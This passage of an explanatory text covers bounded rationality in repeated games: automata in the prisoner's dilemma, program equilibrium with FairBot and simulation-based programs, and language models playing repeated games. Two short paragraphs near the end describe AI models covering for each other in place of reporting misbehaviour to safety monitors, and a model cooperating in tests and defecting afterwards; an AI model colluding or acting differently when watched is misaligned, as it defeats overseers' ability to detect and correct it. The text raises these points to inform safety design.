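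The theory also leaves open much of how two of these agents will play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma they can learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each cares only about the current round. The same theorem shows that they can also learn almost any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. Which pattern they learn depends on details that the two conditions don't specify, such as when each agent runs its tests.

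## Players with limited memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Oesterheld and colleagues describe learning agents that face an endless series of problems, but many interactions have a known last round. When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated a known number of times, standard game theory predicts that perfectly rational players will never cooperate, although both would do far better if they did. Limits on the players' memory can change this prediction.

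### A known last round

Suppose two players meet for exactly 100 rounds, with the earlier payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. In round 100 neither player has later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well, then in round 98, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. The players get 100 points each instead of the 300 each they would get by cooperating in every round.

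No Nash equilibrium of this game leads to any cooperation, not even early cooperation meant to surprise the other player and break the chain. If one did, a player who cooperates in the last round with any cooperation could gain at least 1 point by defecting there instead. The other player was already going to defect in every later round, so they could not punish this defection more harshly.

The argument depends on a known ending. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so the game lasts 10 rounds on average, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3 points per round, or 30 in total. A player who defects immediately expects 5 points in the first round and then 1 in each of nine more, or 14 in total. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, players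 can rationally cooperate when the number of rounds is unknown or infinite.

People often cooperate even when they know the number of rounds. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, find it hard to call this irrational, because these people earn much more than players who always defect. Two players who cooperate do earn more than two who always defect, but either one could earn still more by defecting in the last round while the other cooperates. To justify cooperation, we have to explain what stops a player from defecting in that round.

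### Tit-for-tat as a machine

In the mid-1980s, Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein both replaced the players with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the machine's next state depends on its current state and the other player's move. The current state is the machine's only memory of the game.

The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs two states:

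| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| Punishing | Defect | Friendly | Punishing |

The best reply to tit-for-tat over 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 302 points instead of the 300 from cooperating throughout. A machine needs at least 100 states to do this because it has to count the rounds, with a separate state for each. Its input is the same in every round, since tit-for-tat keeps cooperating. A machine with fewer than 100 states must therefore enter some state twice by round 100, and from then on it repeats the same loop of moves. If it defects in round 100, it must also have defected earlier.

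A smaller machine can still gain a little. With 50 states, it can cooperate 49 times, defect once, and repeat the sequence. The first defection earns 5 points, but tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round and the machine gets 0, so the two rounds earn 1 point less than cooperating twice would. The second defection comes in round 100, too late for retaliation, and gains 2 points, so the machine finishes with 301.

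Players can prevent this by being less forgiving. A "grim" machine also has two states, but it never leaves the punishing state. Defecting against it before round 100 gains at most 2 points and loses at least 2 afterwards, so no machine with fewer than 100 states can beat steady cooperation. If each player's limit is between 2 and 99 states, two grim machines are in equilibrium and cooperate in every round. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives this range, from 2 states to one fewer than the number of rounds, in its account of Neyman's result.

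### Cooperation with more states than rounds

Neyman's 1985 paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, shows that cooperation can survive when players use machines that have many more than 100 states. If it survived only below 100, a player could destroy it by adding one or two states. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the theorem as follows. For any positive integer k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation.

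With k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, for example, the machines could have anywhere from 10 states to a billion, and each player would average at least 2.67 points a round. (Neyman proves only that some number of rounds is large enough, so 1,000 may be too few for k = 3.)

A machine with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, so the equilibrium has to fill its memory with something else. Yue and Mengrui's course slides, *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, outline how a related proof does this. The players begin with random moves that each must memorize. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls these moves "a password to heaven". The players then cooperate for a while before proving to each other that they still remember the opening moves. If either player deviates, the other defects for the rest of the game.

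Memorizing a password takes few rounds but many states. There are about a million possible strings of 20 moves, so a machine that has to tell them apart later needs about a million states. In a game of 1,000 rounds, 20 rounds of random moves are therefore enough to fill a memory of a million states, and each further round of random moves doubles the number needed. If the machine also had to keep track of all 1,000 rounds, it would need a state for each combination of string and round, or about a billion.

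This also suggests that cooperation must break down when the machines' memories are too large to fill before the game ends. Filling a memory of 2ⁿ states takes about n rounds, which leaves no time to cooperate in a game of n rounds. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports a 1994 theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that if both machines in an n-round prisoner's dilemma have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. For 100 rounds, that is 2⁹⁹ states, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Neyman later showed, in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, that limiting one player is enough to make cooperation possible in a long game. This holds if that player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds and both machines have at least as many states as there are rounds.

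These limits on the number of states amount to very little computer memory. A memory of 99 bits, or about 12 bytes, has 2⁹⁹ states, and counting to 100 takes only 7 bits. A computer with 8 megabytes has 67 million bits, so by this measure the theorems would allow cooperation only in games much longer than 67 million rounds. A limit on the number of states is therefore a poor explanation of why two ordinary computer programs would cooperate for 100 rounds, though it may be a better explanation for people, because they lose count easily.

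### When each state has a cost

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) models a game that goes on forever and lets each player use a machine with any finite number of states. Each player cares first about its average payoff, and chooses the machine with fewer states when two machines would give the same payoff. Every state therefore counts slightly against a machine, whether or not the player uses it.

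Cooperation can break down even without a last round if players want to save memory. Suppose both use tit-for-tat. They always cooperate, so neither ever enters the punishing state, and each can drop it without losing any points. Both then have one-state machines that always cooperate, and either can gain by switching to one that always defects. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so keeping it looks like a waste of memory. Rubinstein compares the loss of the threat to the decay of institutions and human abilities that nobody uses regularly.

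The original model requires each player's machine to remain the best choice at every stage of the game, which makes steady cooperation impossible. The players can either defect every round or take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 2.5 points a round if the turns are equal. Turn-taking survives because the threat that enforces it needs no extra state. A player who is due a turn keeps defecting until the other gives way, and it already uses the defecting state in normal play.

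Rubinstein and Dilip Abreu later found a way for players to cooperate when they can't change machines after the start. Rubinstein describes a machine that begins in a "Showoff" state, where it defects. It moves to a cooperative state only after the other player defects too, and returns to Showoff if the other player defects again. Two of these machines defect once and then cooperate forever. Neither player can drop the Showoff state, because then the pair would never start cooperating.

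In that example, exploiting a cooperator yields 4. If it yielded 5, a one-state machine that always defects would get 1 and 5 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as from cooperation. The players would then have to begin with two rounds of defection instead of one, which would cut that machine's average to 7/3. In either version, a player who could simplify its machine during the game would drop the Showoff states as soon as cooperation began, and cooperation would unravel as before.

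Other details of the model matter too. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) also make memory costly but let players choose their machines at random. They find that every achievable pair of average payoffs, including the pair from steady cooperation, can then arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure for itself.

### Putting a price on computation

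Halpern and Pass give a general definition that covers many kinds of cost. Each player i chooses a machine, which receives the player's private information tᵢ, possibly along with some random bits, and outputs an act. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, which might be the running time, the memory used or the length of the program. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ(t, a, c)

where t lists the private information, a the players' acts and c the complexities of their machines. A set of machines is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff by switching to a different machine.

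As in bounded optimality, the players choose programs instead of acts. Halpern and Pass don't reduce a player's payoff for the computation needed to work out which program is best. They think this is appropriate for players with enough experience of the game.

In Halpern and Pass's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each machine receives the other player's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. Any machine that uses memory incurs a penalty. Payoffs are discounted by a factor δ each round, so a point in the next round is worth δ points now. Halpern and Pass prove that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if the game has N > 2 rounds, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and the penalty for memory is at least 2δᴺ.

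With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a discount factor of 0.95 and no discount on the first round, defecting in round 100 gains 2 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.0125. (Halpern and Pass discount the first round as well, which would make it 0.0118.) Steady cooperation is worth about 59.6 over the whole game. If counting the rounds costs more than 0.0125, which is about 0.02% of that, it isn't worth doing. A machine without memory could try defecting at random, but it would probably defect too early and provoke retaliation. Here is how the gain depends on the length of the game:

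| Rounds | Gain from defecting only in the last round |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.0125 |
| 200 | 0.00007 |

Most of this decline comes from discounting. A point in round 100 is worth only 0.6% as much as a point in round 1. Without discounting, the last defection gains 2 points however long the game is, so the penalty for counting would have to be at least 2 points to prevent it. A computer can count a million rounds with only 20 bits. If the players are programs that value later rounds as much as earlier ones, the penalty for counting is unlikely to stop them from defecting at the end.

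Cooperation also depends on which kinds of memory lower a player's payoff. In Rubinstein's model, the ability to punish lowers a player's payoff even if it is never used, while Halpern and Pass let players react to the last move without a deduction. If they deducted for that too, a machine that always cooperates would earn as much from playing against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does, but with a smaller deduction, so tit-for-tat would no longer be an equilibrium. Deductions for counting rounds protect cooperation but deductions for the ability to retaliate undermine it, so knowing that memory lowers payoffs isn't enough to predict whether bounded players will cooperate.

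This approach faces the same objection as resource-rational analysis. Halpern and Pass concede that someone who can freely choose the penalties for computation can make any computable strategies an equilibrium. To test whether counting rounds takes effort that affects play, they suggest an experiment that gives some players a counter showing how many rounds remain. If those players behave differently, the effort of counting probably affected how the others played.

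### Games with no equilibrium, or none that anyone can find

A game can also lack an equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and in the usual equilibrium both players choose each move with a probability of one third. Suppose that each player uses a machine to play, and that this reduces the player's payoff by 1 if the machine always makes the same move and by 2 if it randomizes. Against an opponent who randomizes evenly, every move averages 0 before the deduction, so a player gets −1 by always playing rock and −2 by randomizing. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomizing and has a smaller deduction, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if neither player randomizes, at least one of them isn't winning and can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

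Halpern and Pass find the same problem even if the first 10,000 steps of computation don't count against the player. A program that uses a limited number of fair coin tosses can't produce a probability of exactly one third, because the number of possible sequences of tosses is a power of 2, which 3 doesn't divide. But it can come extremely close by tossing twice, assigning a different move to each of three of the four results, and starting again if it gets the fourth.

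This second case doesn't matter for most purposes, because no player could gain a noticeable amount by exploiting the difference. The first case also matters little if randomizing reduces a player's payoff only slightly. If it reduces the payoff by only 0.01 more than a fixed move does, two players who randomize evenly can each gain at most 0.01 by switching. Halpern and Pass add that, under some technical conditions, an equilibrium always exists when randomizing carries no such penalty.

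In practice, a player only has to be unpredictable to the opponent it faces. Halpern and Pass point out that professional tennis players alternate between serving left and right too often to be random. This pattern can still be an equilibrium if detecting it would take the receiver more effort than it is worth.

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomize, but finding one may be too hard. Computer scientists place this search in a class of problems called PPAD. Roughly, a program could solve any problem in this class by following a path step by step to its end, but the path may be exponentially long. According to Yue and Mengrui, Papadimitriou first showed that finding an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD for games with four or more players, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. As with NP-hard problems, nobody knows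 a fast general method.

*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated three-player game is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a two-player game played once. The threat of punishment can sustain many different outcomes in a repeated game, but with three players this doesn't make an equilibrium easy enough to find.

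These results make it doubtful that bounded players in a large, unfamiliar game will be in equilibrium, though they don't affect the prisoner's dilemma, whose equilibria are easy to check by hand. Halpern and Pass's definition doesn't address this doubt, since it assumes the players already know which machines are best.

### What a larger memory can gain

A player with more memory can sometimes exploit one with less. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they don't. Players with unlimited memory randomize and break even on average. But Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that a machine with enough memory can eventually beat a machine with little memory in every round.

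Neyman's construction shows how a large machine can beat a small one. If the small machine has n states, the large one guesses its next n moves and plays the winning replies. If a guess is wrong, the large machine tries another. If all n moves are right, the small machine's next state must be one it has already been in during those rounds. The large machine then guesses where the loop began, and if that guess is also right, the small machine repeats the loop and loses every round.

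The large machine has a lasting advantage only if its number of states grows exponentially with n. For a small machine with 20 states, there are about a million possible sequences to guess, and the construction uses at least 400 million states. That is only about 29 bits of memory, which any computer has. Time is the greater obstacle, since Neyman's proof guarantees the result only after more than 8 billion rounds.

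A small machine is better protected in the prisoner's dilemma, because a one-state machine that always defects gets at least 1 point a round against any opponent. A player with more memory may also have good reason to keep cooperation going. Halpern and Pass describe an equilibrium in which only one player is penalized for using memory. That player uses tit-for-tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 100 rounds without discounting, they score 297 and 302. Compared with cooperating in every round, the player with better memory gains 2 points and the other loses 3.

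### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have begun to test whether language models take advantage of a known ending. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared two versions of a repeated game, one with a fixed and known number of rounds and one that continued after each round with a stated probability. If the models reasoned backwards from the end, they would at least defect in the last round of the fixed version.

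None of the models tested did this kind of reasoning. An instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the ending was uncertain, but its behavior didn't depend on how close the last round was. It seems to have learned a general association between fixed-length games and less cooperation. Smaller models and models without instruction tuning responded the same way in both versions. These are all small models by current standards, though, and the study cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which frontier models did defect in the last round.

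A larger experiment found that models differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) analyzed 7,668 ten-round games played by 25 models. One group of models still cooperated most of the time in round 10, when nobody could punish a defection, and they mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning. People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Another group defected throughout, whatever the opponent did. Neither group cooperated until the last round and then defected, which is what a player who could count the rounds would do against tit-for-tat. The models that kept cooperating may value cooperation for its own sake, or they may not reason backwards from the last round. The results fit both explanations.

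Comparing models' play with backward induction makes sense only if the models know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) originally made this comparison and found cooperation rates of 89 to 95% through round 15. The researchers later corrected the comparison because nobody had told the models which round would be the last. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in such a game, so the high rates weren't evidence of a failure to reason backwards.

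These experiments are weak tests of the theorems about memory. An automaton needs only ten states to count ten rounds, and a language model usually has the earlier rounds in its prompt, so a lack of memory is unlikely to explain cooperation in round 10. A penalty for counting could explain it only if the penalty were high, at least 1.26 points with a discount factor of 0.95. The theorems also assume that each player uses the best machine it can against the other's, and developers don't select language models that way. The experiment Halpern and Pass propose would be more informative. Researchers could tell a model the total number of rounds in every game, but show it a count of the remaining rounds in only half of the games. If the model defected in the last round only when it had the counter, difficulty keeping count would plausibly explain its cooperation in the other games.

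## Programs that read each other's source code with limited time

In a game played only once, players cannot punish a defection in a later round. But if the players are computer programs, each can read the other's source code before moving and base its move on what it finds.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to allocate. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it. Each also values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar. If both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. If only one pays for climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the usual theory predicts that both will clean their streets. If AI systems with public code manage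 the funds, the funds may be able to do better.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other player's source code as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, which means that neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

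The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), two players who submit this program get 3 each. If either player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The usual argument for defecting assumes the other player's move stays fixed, but here a player who changes programs also changes the other player's move.

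This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The players would have to agree on the exact text in advance. The two charitable funds might not be able to, since each fund's system may need code for its own causes.

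### Why the programs can't just run each other

A better program would respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, but if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on forever.

A time limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each program has one second. By the time one program starts simulating the other, it has less than a second left, so it can't simulate the other's full run. Both run out of time and need a default move. If the default is to defect, they both defect. If the default is to cooperate, an opponent can exploit them by idling for a second and then defecting.

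### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can sometimes prove what another program does without running it. Suppose the opponent's code does a trillion steps of arithmetic, ignores the result and cooperates. A program that reads this code can prove in a few lines that the opponent cooperates.

The program that Critch calls FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector cooperates.

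FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is harder to see. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both would fail to find a proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and every one of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system for arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. This is surprising because the quoted sentence sounds harmless. For example, a system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A system that proves only truths can therefore prove such a sentence only when P is both true and provable in that system.

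Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Mutual cooperation follows in four steps:

1. If P has a proof, FairBot's search finds it, and FairBot then cooperates, so P is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on FairBot's code, so the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

Löb's own argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then P is true." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together with S, this gives a proof of P, and we assumed that P is true if it has a proof. So if S has a proof, P is true. This statement is S itself, so we have proved S, and P follows. No step requires running a program, so the endless chain of simulations never starts.

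Critch argues that a FairBot can't find its proof and then defect against a cooperating opponent. Defecting might seem better at that point because the opponent's move no longer depends on what FairBot does next, but a program that defected then would have different code, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates. This is another reason to judge programs instead of single acts. Conitzer and Oesterheld note as a drawback that the theory assumes rational designers and doesn't explain how an agent could work out for itself that it should behave like FairBot.

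### When the search has to stop

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studied programs like FairBot that could search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. This breaks step 1, because P might have a proof that is too long for FairBot to find.

Critch repairs the argument with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let P(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that if P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then P(k) is true. Then there is some threshold such that the system can prove P(k) for every k above it. (The theorem needs mild assumptions about how compactly the system can write proofs about proofs.)

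It works because the same general argument covers every limit above the threshold, so its length is fixed. To apply that argument to a particular limit k, the proof only has to include k, which takes about 20 binary digits for a million and 40 for a trillion. Raising the limit from a million to a trillion allows a million times as many characters but lengthens the proof by only a small multiple of 20. "Large enough" means that k exceeds the length of the fixed argument plus the part that grows with the digits of k. Below the threshold, the search may find nothing, and then both programs defect. Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it.

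The theorem also covers programs that differ. Two programs with limits of a million and a trillion will cooperate if both limits are above a common threshold, each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each searches somewhat further when the opponent's code is longer. Extra computing power doesn't help the stronger player exploit the weaker one, since FairBot never cooperates with a defector. But if the weaker player's limit is too low to find the proof, both players get 1 instead of 3, so the stronger player has a reason to submit a program that is easy to verify.

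But a limit on proof length is very different from a limit on time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and a program that tried them all could not finish in any practical amount of time. A faster prover could skip most of them, but then step 1 would no longer hold automatically, because it assumes that FairBot finds a proof whenever one exists within the length limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call the full search computationally impractical. They prove what their programs would do instead of running them, and use the proof checker Lean to verify the results. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code for this.

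A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Strangely, two copies of this program defect against each other. If there is a proof that the program defects against its copy, the program finds it and defects, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Against FairBot, the trusting program cooperates while FairBot defects, so it gets 0 and FairBot gets 5. Critch and two coauthors had left this last pairing as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system by showing that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

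Other pairings are still undecided because they depend on one program proving that another's search will fail. If a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing, proving that may take more than k characters. FairBot may then defect against a program that would have cooperated. A program with a higher limit might find the proof, so computing power can affect the outcome even if it can't be used to exploit FairBot.

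### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability, ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating anything. Every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

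Suppose ε is 5%. Here is how the program does against various opponents, with the usual payoffs:

| Opponent | How often Oesterheld's program cooperates | Its payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates half the time | 52.5% | 2.21 | 2.34 |
| Always defects | 5% | 0.95 | 1.20 |

An opponent that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability p gets 1.2 + 2.75p − 0.95p², which is highest when p is 1, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium. Unlike FairBot, the program does worse against a defector than it would by always defecting, but only by 0.05. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat because it "starts" by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, although only one round is actually played.

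The length of the chain is random because each run has a 5% chance of being the last, so each player needs 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average. No fixed deadline guarantees that the chain will finish, but fewer than 0.6% of chains need more than 100 runs. Lowering ε to 1% reduces a constant defector's payoff to 1.04 but raises the average to 100 runs. Raising ε to 20% cuts the average to 5 runs but increases the defector's payoff to 1.80. If ε is more than a third, cooperation stops being an equilibrium, because an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally.

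A player with little computing power can shorten the chain for both sides by using a larger ε. If one program's ε is 5% and the other's is 1%, the average is about 33 runs, compared with 100 if both use 1%. But the weaker player still has to run the stronger player's program. If that program normally takes a data center a minute to make a decision, someone with a laptop can't copy its move before the deadline, whatever ε is.

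*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that FairBot and Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with each other. If FairBot finds a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot, so Löb's theorem applies as before. Programs whose designers chose different methods could therefore still cooperate, which they couldn't do if each cooperated only with exact copies of itself.

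### More players and other outcomes

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program draw a random number of steps at the start. The program then simulates all the players at earlier steps, so every chain of simulations must end.

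These generalized programs always stop, but their expected running time can be infinite. The number of simulations multiplies at each level, so rare runs can last long enough to make the average infinite. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store results instead of recomputing them, the expected time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

Tennenholtz proved that exact-copy programs can sustain any outcome that players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for their simulation-based programs if all the players share a source of random numbers. Without that shared source, simulation-based programs can't sustain every outcome that exact-copy programs can.

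Their example involves three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, unless the other two both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. A single lawyer has no effect on a defector. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time and makes the same choice throughout any one simulation. Each of the other two programs simulates it separately, and each simulation shows only cooperation a quarter of the time, so both detect the defection in only 9 cases out of 16. Even if they respond as harshly as they can, the defector averages more than 10.6. If the programs shared random numbers, both simulations would show defection whenever the pirate was actually going to defect.

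### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

A language model can predict what a program will do by reading its code, without a formal proof or a full simulation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this on 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84.2% with every name replaced by a meaningless string. Weaker models did much better when they reasoned in writing. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code.

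An accuracy of 88% might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an opponent predicts a player's move correctly 88% of the time, cooperates when it predicts cooperation, and defects otherwise. The player gets 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average by cooperating, and 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 5 = 1.48 by defecting. Cooperating is better whenever the accuracy is above 5/7, or about 71%. But this assumes that the opponent predicts cooperators and defectors equally well. The benchmark's programs came from a research library, and a player who wanted to be misread would write much more confusing code.

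Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs for two games. The model wrote ten programs in each run, and before writing each one after the first, it could look at the opponent's previous code. Each program played a game of 10 rounds. Some agents had instructions simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted more exploitation but didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

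The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they mostly became simple variants of tit-for-tat. The cooperation in these experiments is weak evidence for program equilibrium because repetition alone could explain it. In a simulated population where types with higher average payoffs spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could be stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other game, where players collect colored coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

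Duclaux and colleagues ran a similar simulation with eight fixed programs, including FairBot, that play one round. When the programs could read each other fully, every population they sampled ended in complete cooperation. They then gave each program only the probability that its opponent was each of the eight. Cooperation appeared abruptly as this information improved. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it could identify it. All the populations defected when 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity was removed, and all of them cooperated when 48% was removed. The exact figure depends on the eight programs and the payoffs, but as in the simpler calculation above, players can cooperate without reading each other perfectly.

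### From short programs to AI systems

The proof-based results apply to programs of a few lines, while an advanced AI system may be a neural network with billions of weights. Cooper and colleagues say that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. Simulation looks more promising because it only requires running the network, but each player has to give the other a working copy of itself. Players might instead base their decisions on a measure of how similar they are, as in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Two copies of the same commercial model could learn that they are similar without any proofs, but two models from rival companies might find little similarity and defect.

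Reading a program's source code helps only if that code is what runs. A company could publish a cooperative model and secretly run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such a swap undetected, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing the model beforehand doesn't help if it can tell a test from a real game, since it can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards.

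The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a swap gains 5 if nobody notices it and leads to mutual defection if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, swapping is worth 5 − 4d on average, compared with 3 for cooperating honestly, so swapping is worse than cooperating if d is more than one half. Some settings already provide much better guarantees. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) mentions smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which can inspect each other. The network itself executes the published code, so a player can't secretly substitute another program. But smart contracts are short programs, and running a large neural network that way would be far more expensive.

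Cooperation between AI systems can also be bad for everyone else. Some safety methods rely on one model to report another's misbehavior. If each model would do better by reporting but both would prefer that neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means covering for each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers of such methods control how much the models can learn about one another. The charitable funds need the opposite, so whether transparency is desirable depends on how the players' agreement affects others.

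Transparency can even harm one of the players. Suppose Row submits a program that defects 60% of the time against one particular program, Q, and always defects against any other. Q always cooperates with Row's program and defects against all others. If Column submits Q, Row gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and Column gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Column can't gain by switching, because any other program would get at most 1, and neither can Row, because Q would defect against a different program. This is therefore a program equilibrium, just like the outcome in which both get 3, and it works only because Column can read Row's code and see that the threat is real. The definition doesn't favor the fair outcome, so a player who can publish an unchangeable program before the other chooses may be able to pick the equilibrium.

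## Committing first in a bargaining conflict with a model that may be wrong

When a player can gain by publishing an unchangeable program before its opponent chooses, both players have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems in this position might bind themselves long before they have thought carefully about the commitment. Thinking longer would improve an agent's plan, but it would also give the other side time to commit first.

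Kokotajlo uses both "bullies" and "cowards" to describe agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse. In everyday dealings they have a reputation to protect, since giving in attracts more bullies, but this may not restrain them when a single encounter has very high stakes.

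### The race

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can yield or hold firm.

| | Column yields | Column holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row holds firm** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

If Row visibly throws away the steering wheel, Row can no longer yield. Column then does better by yielding, which gets it 1 instead of −10, and Row gets 4.

Suppose each driver can either commit to holding firm at the start or wait and respond. A driver who waits yields to one who has committed, and two drivers who wait agree that both will yield. If the other driver commits early with probability p, the expected utilities are

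EU(commit) = 4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

EU(wait) = 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p

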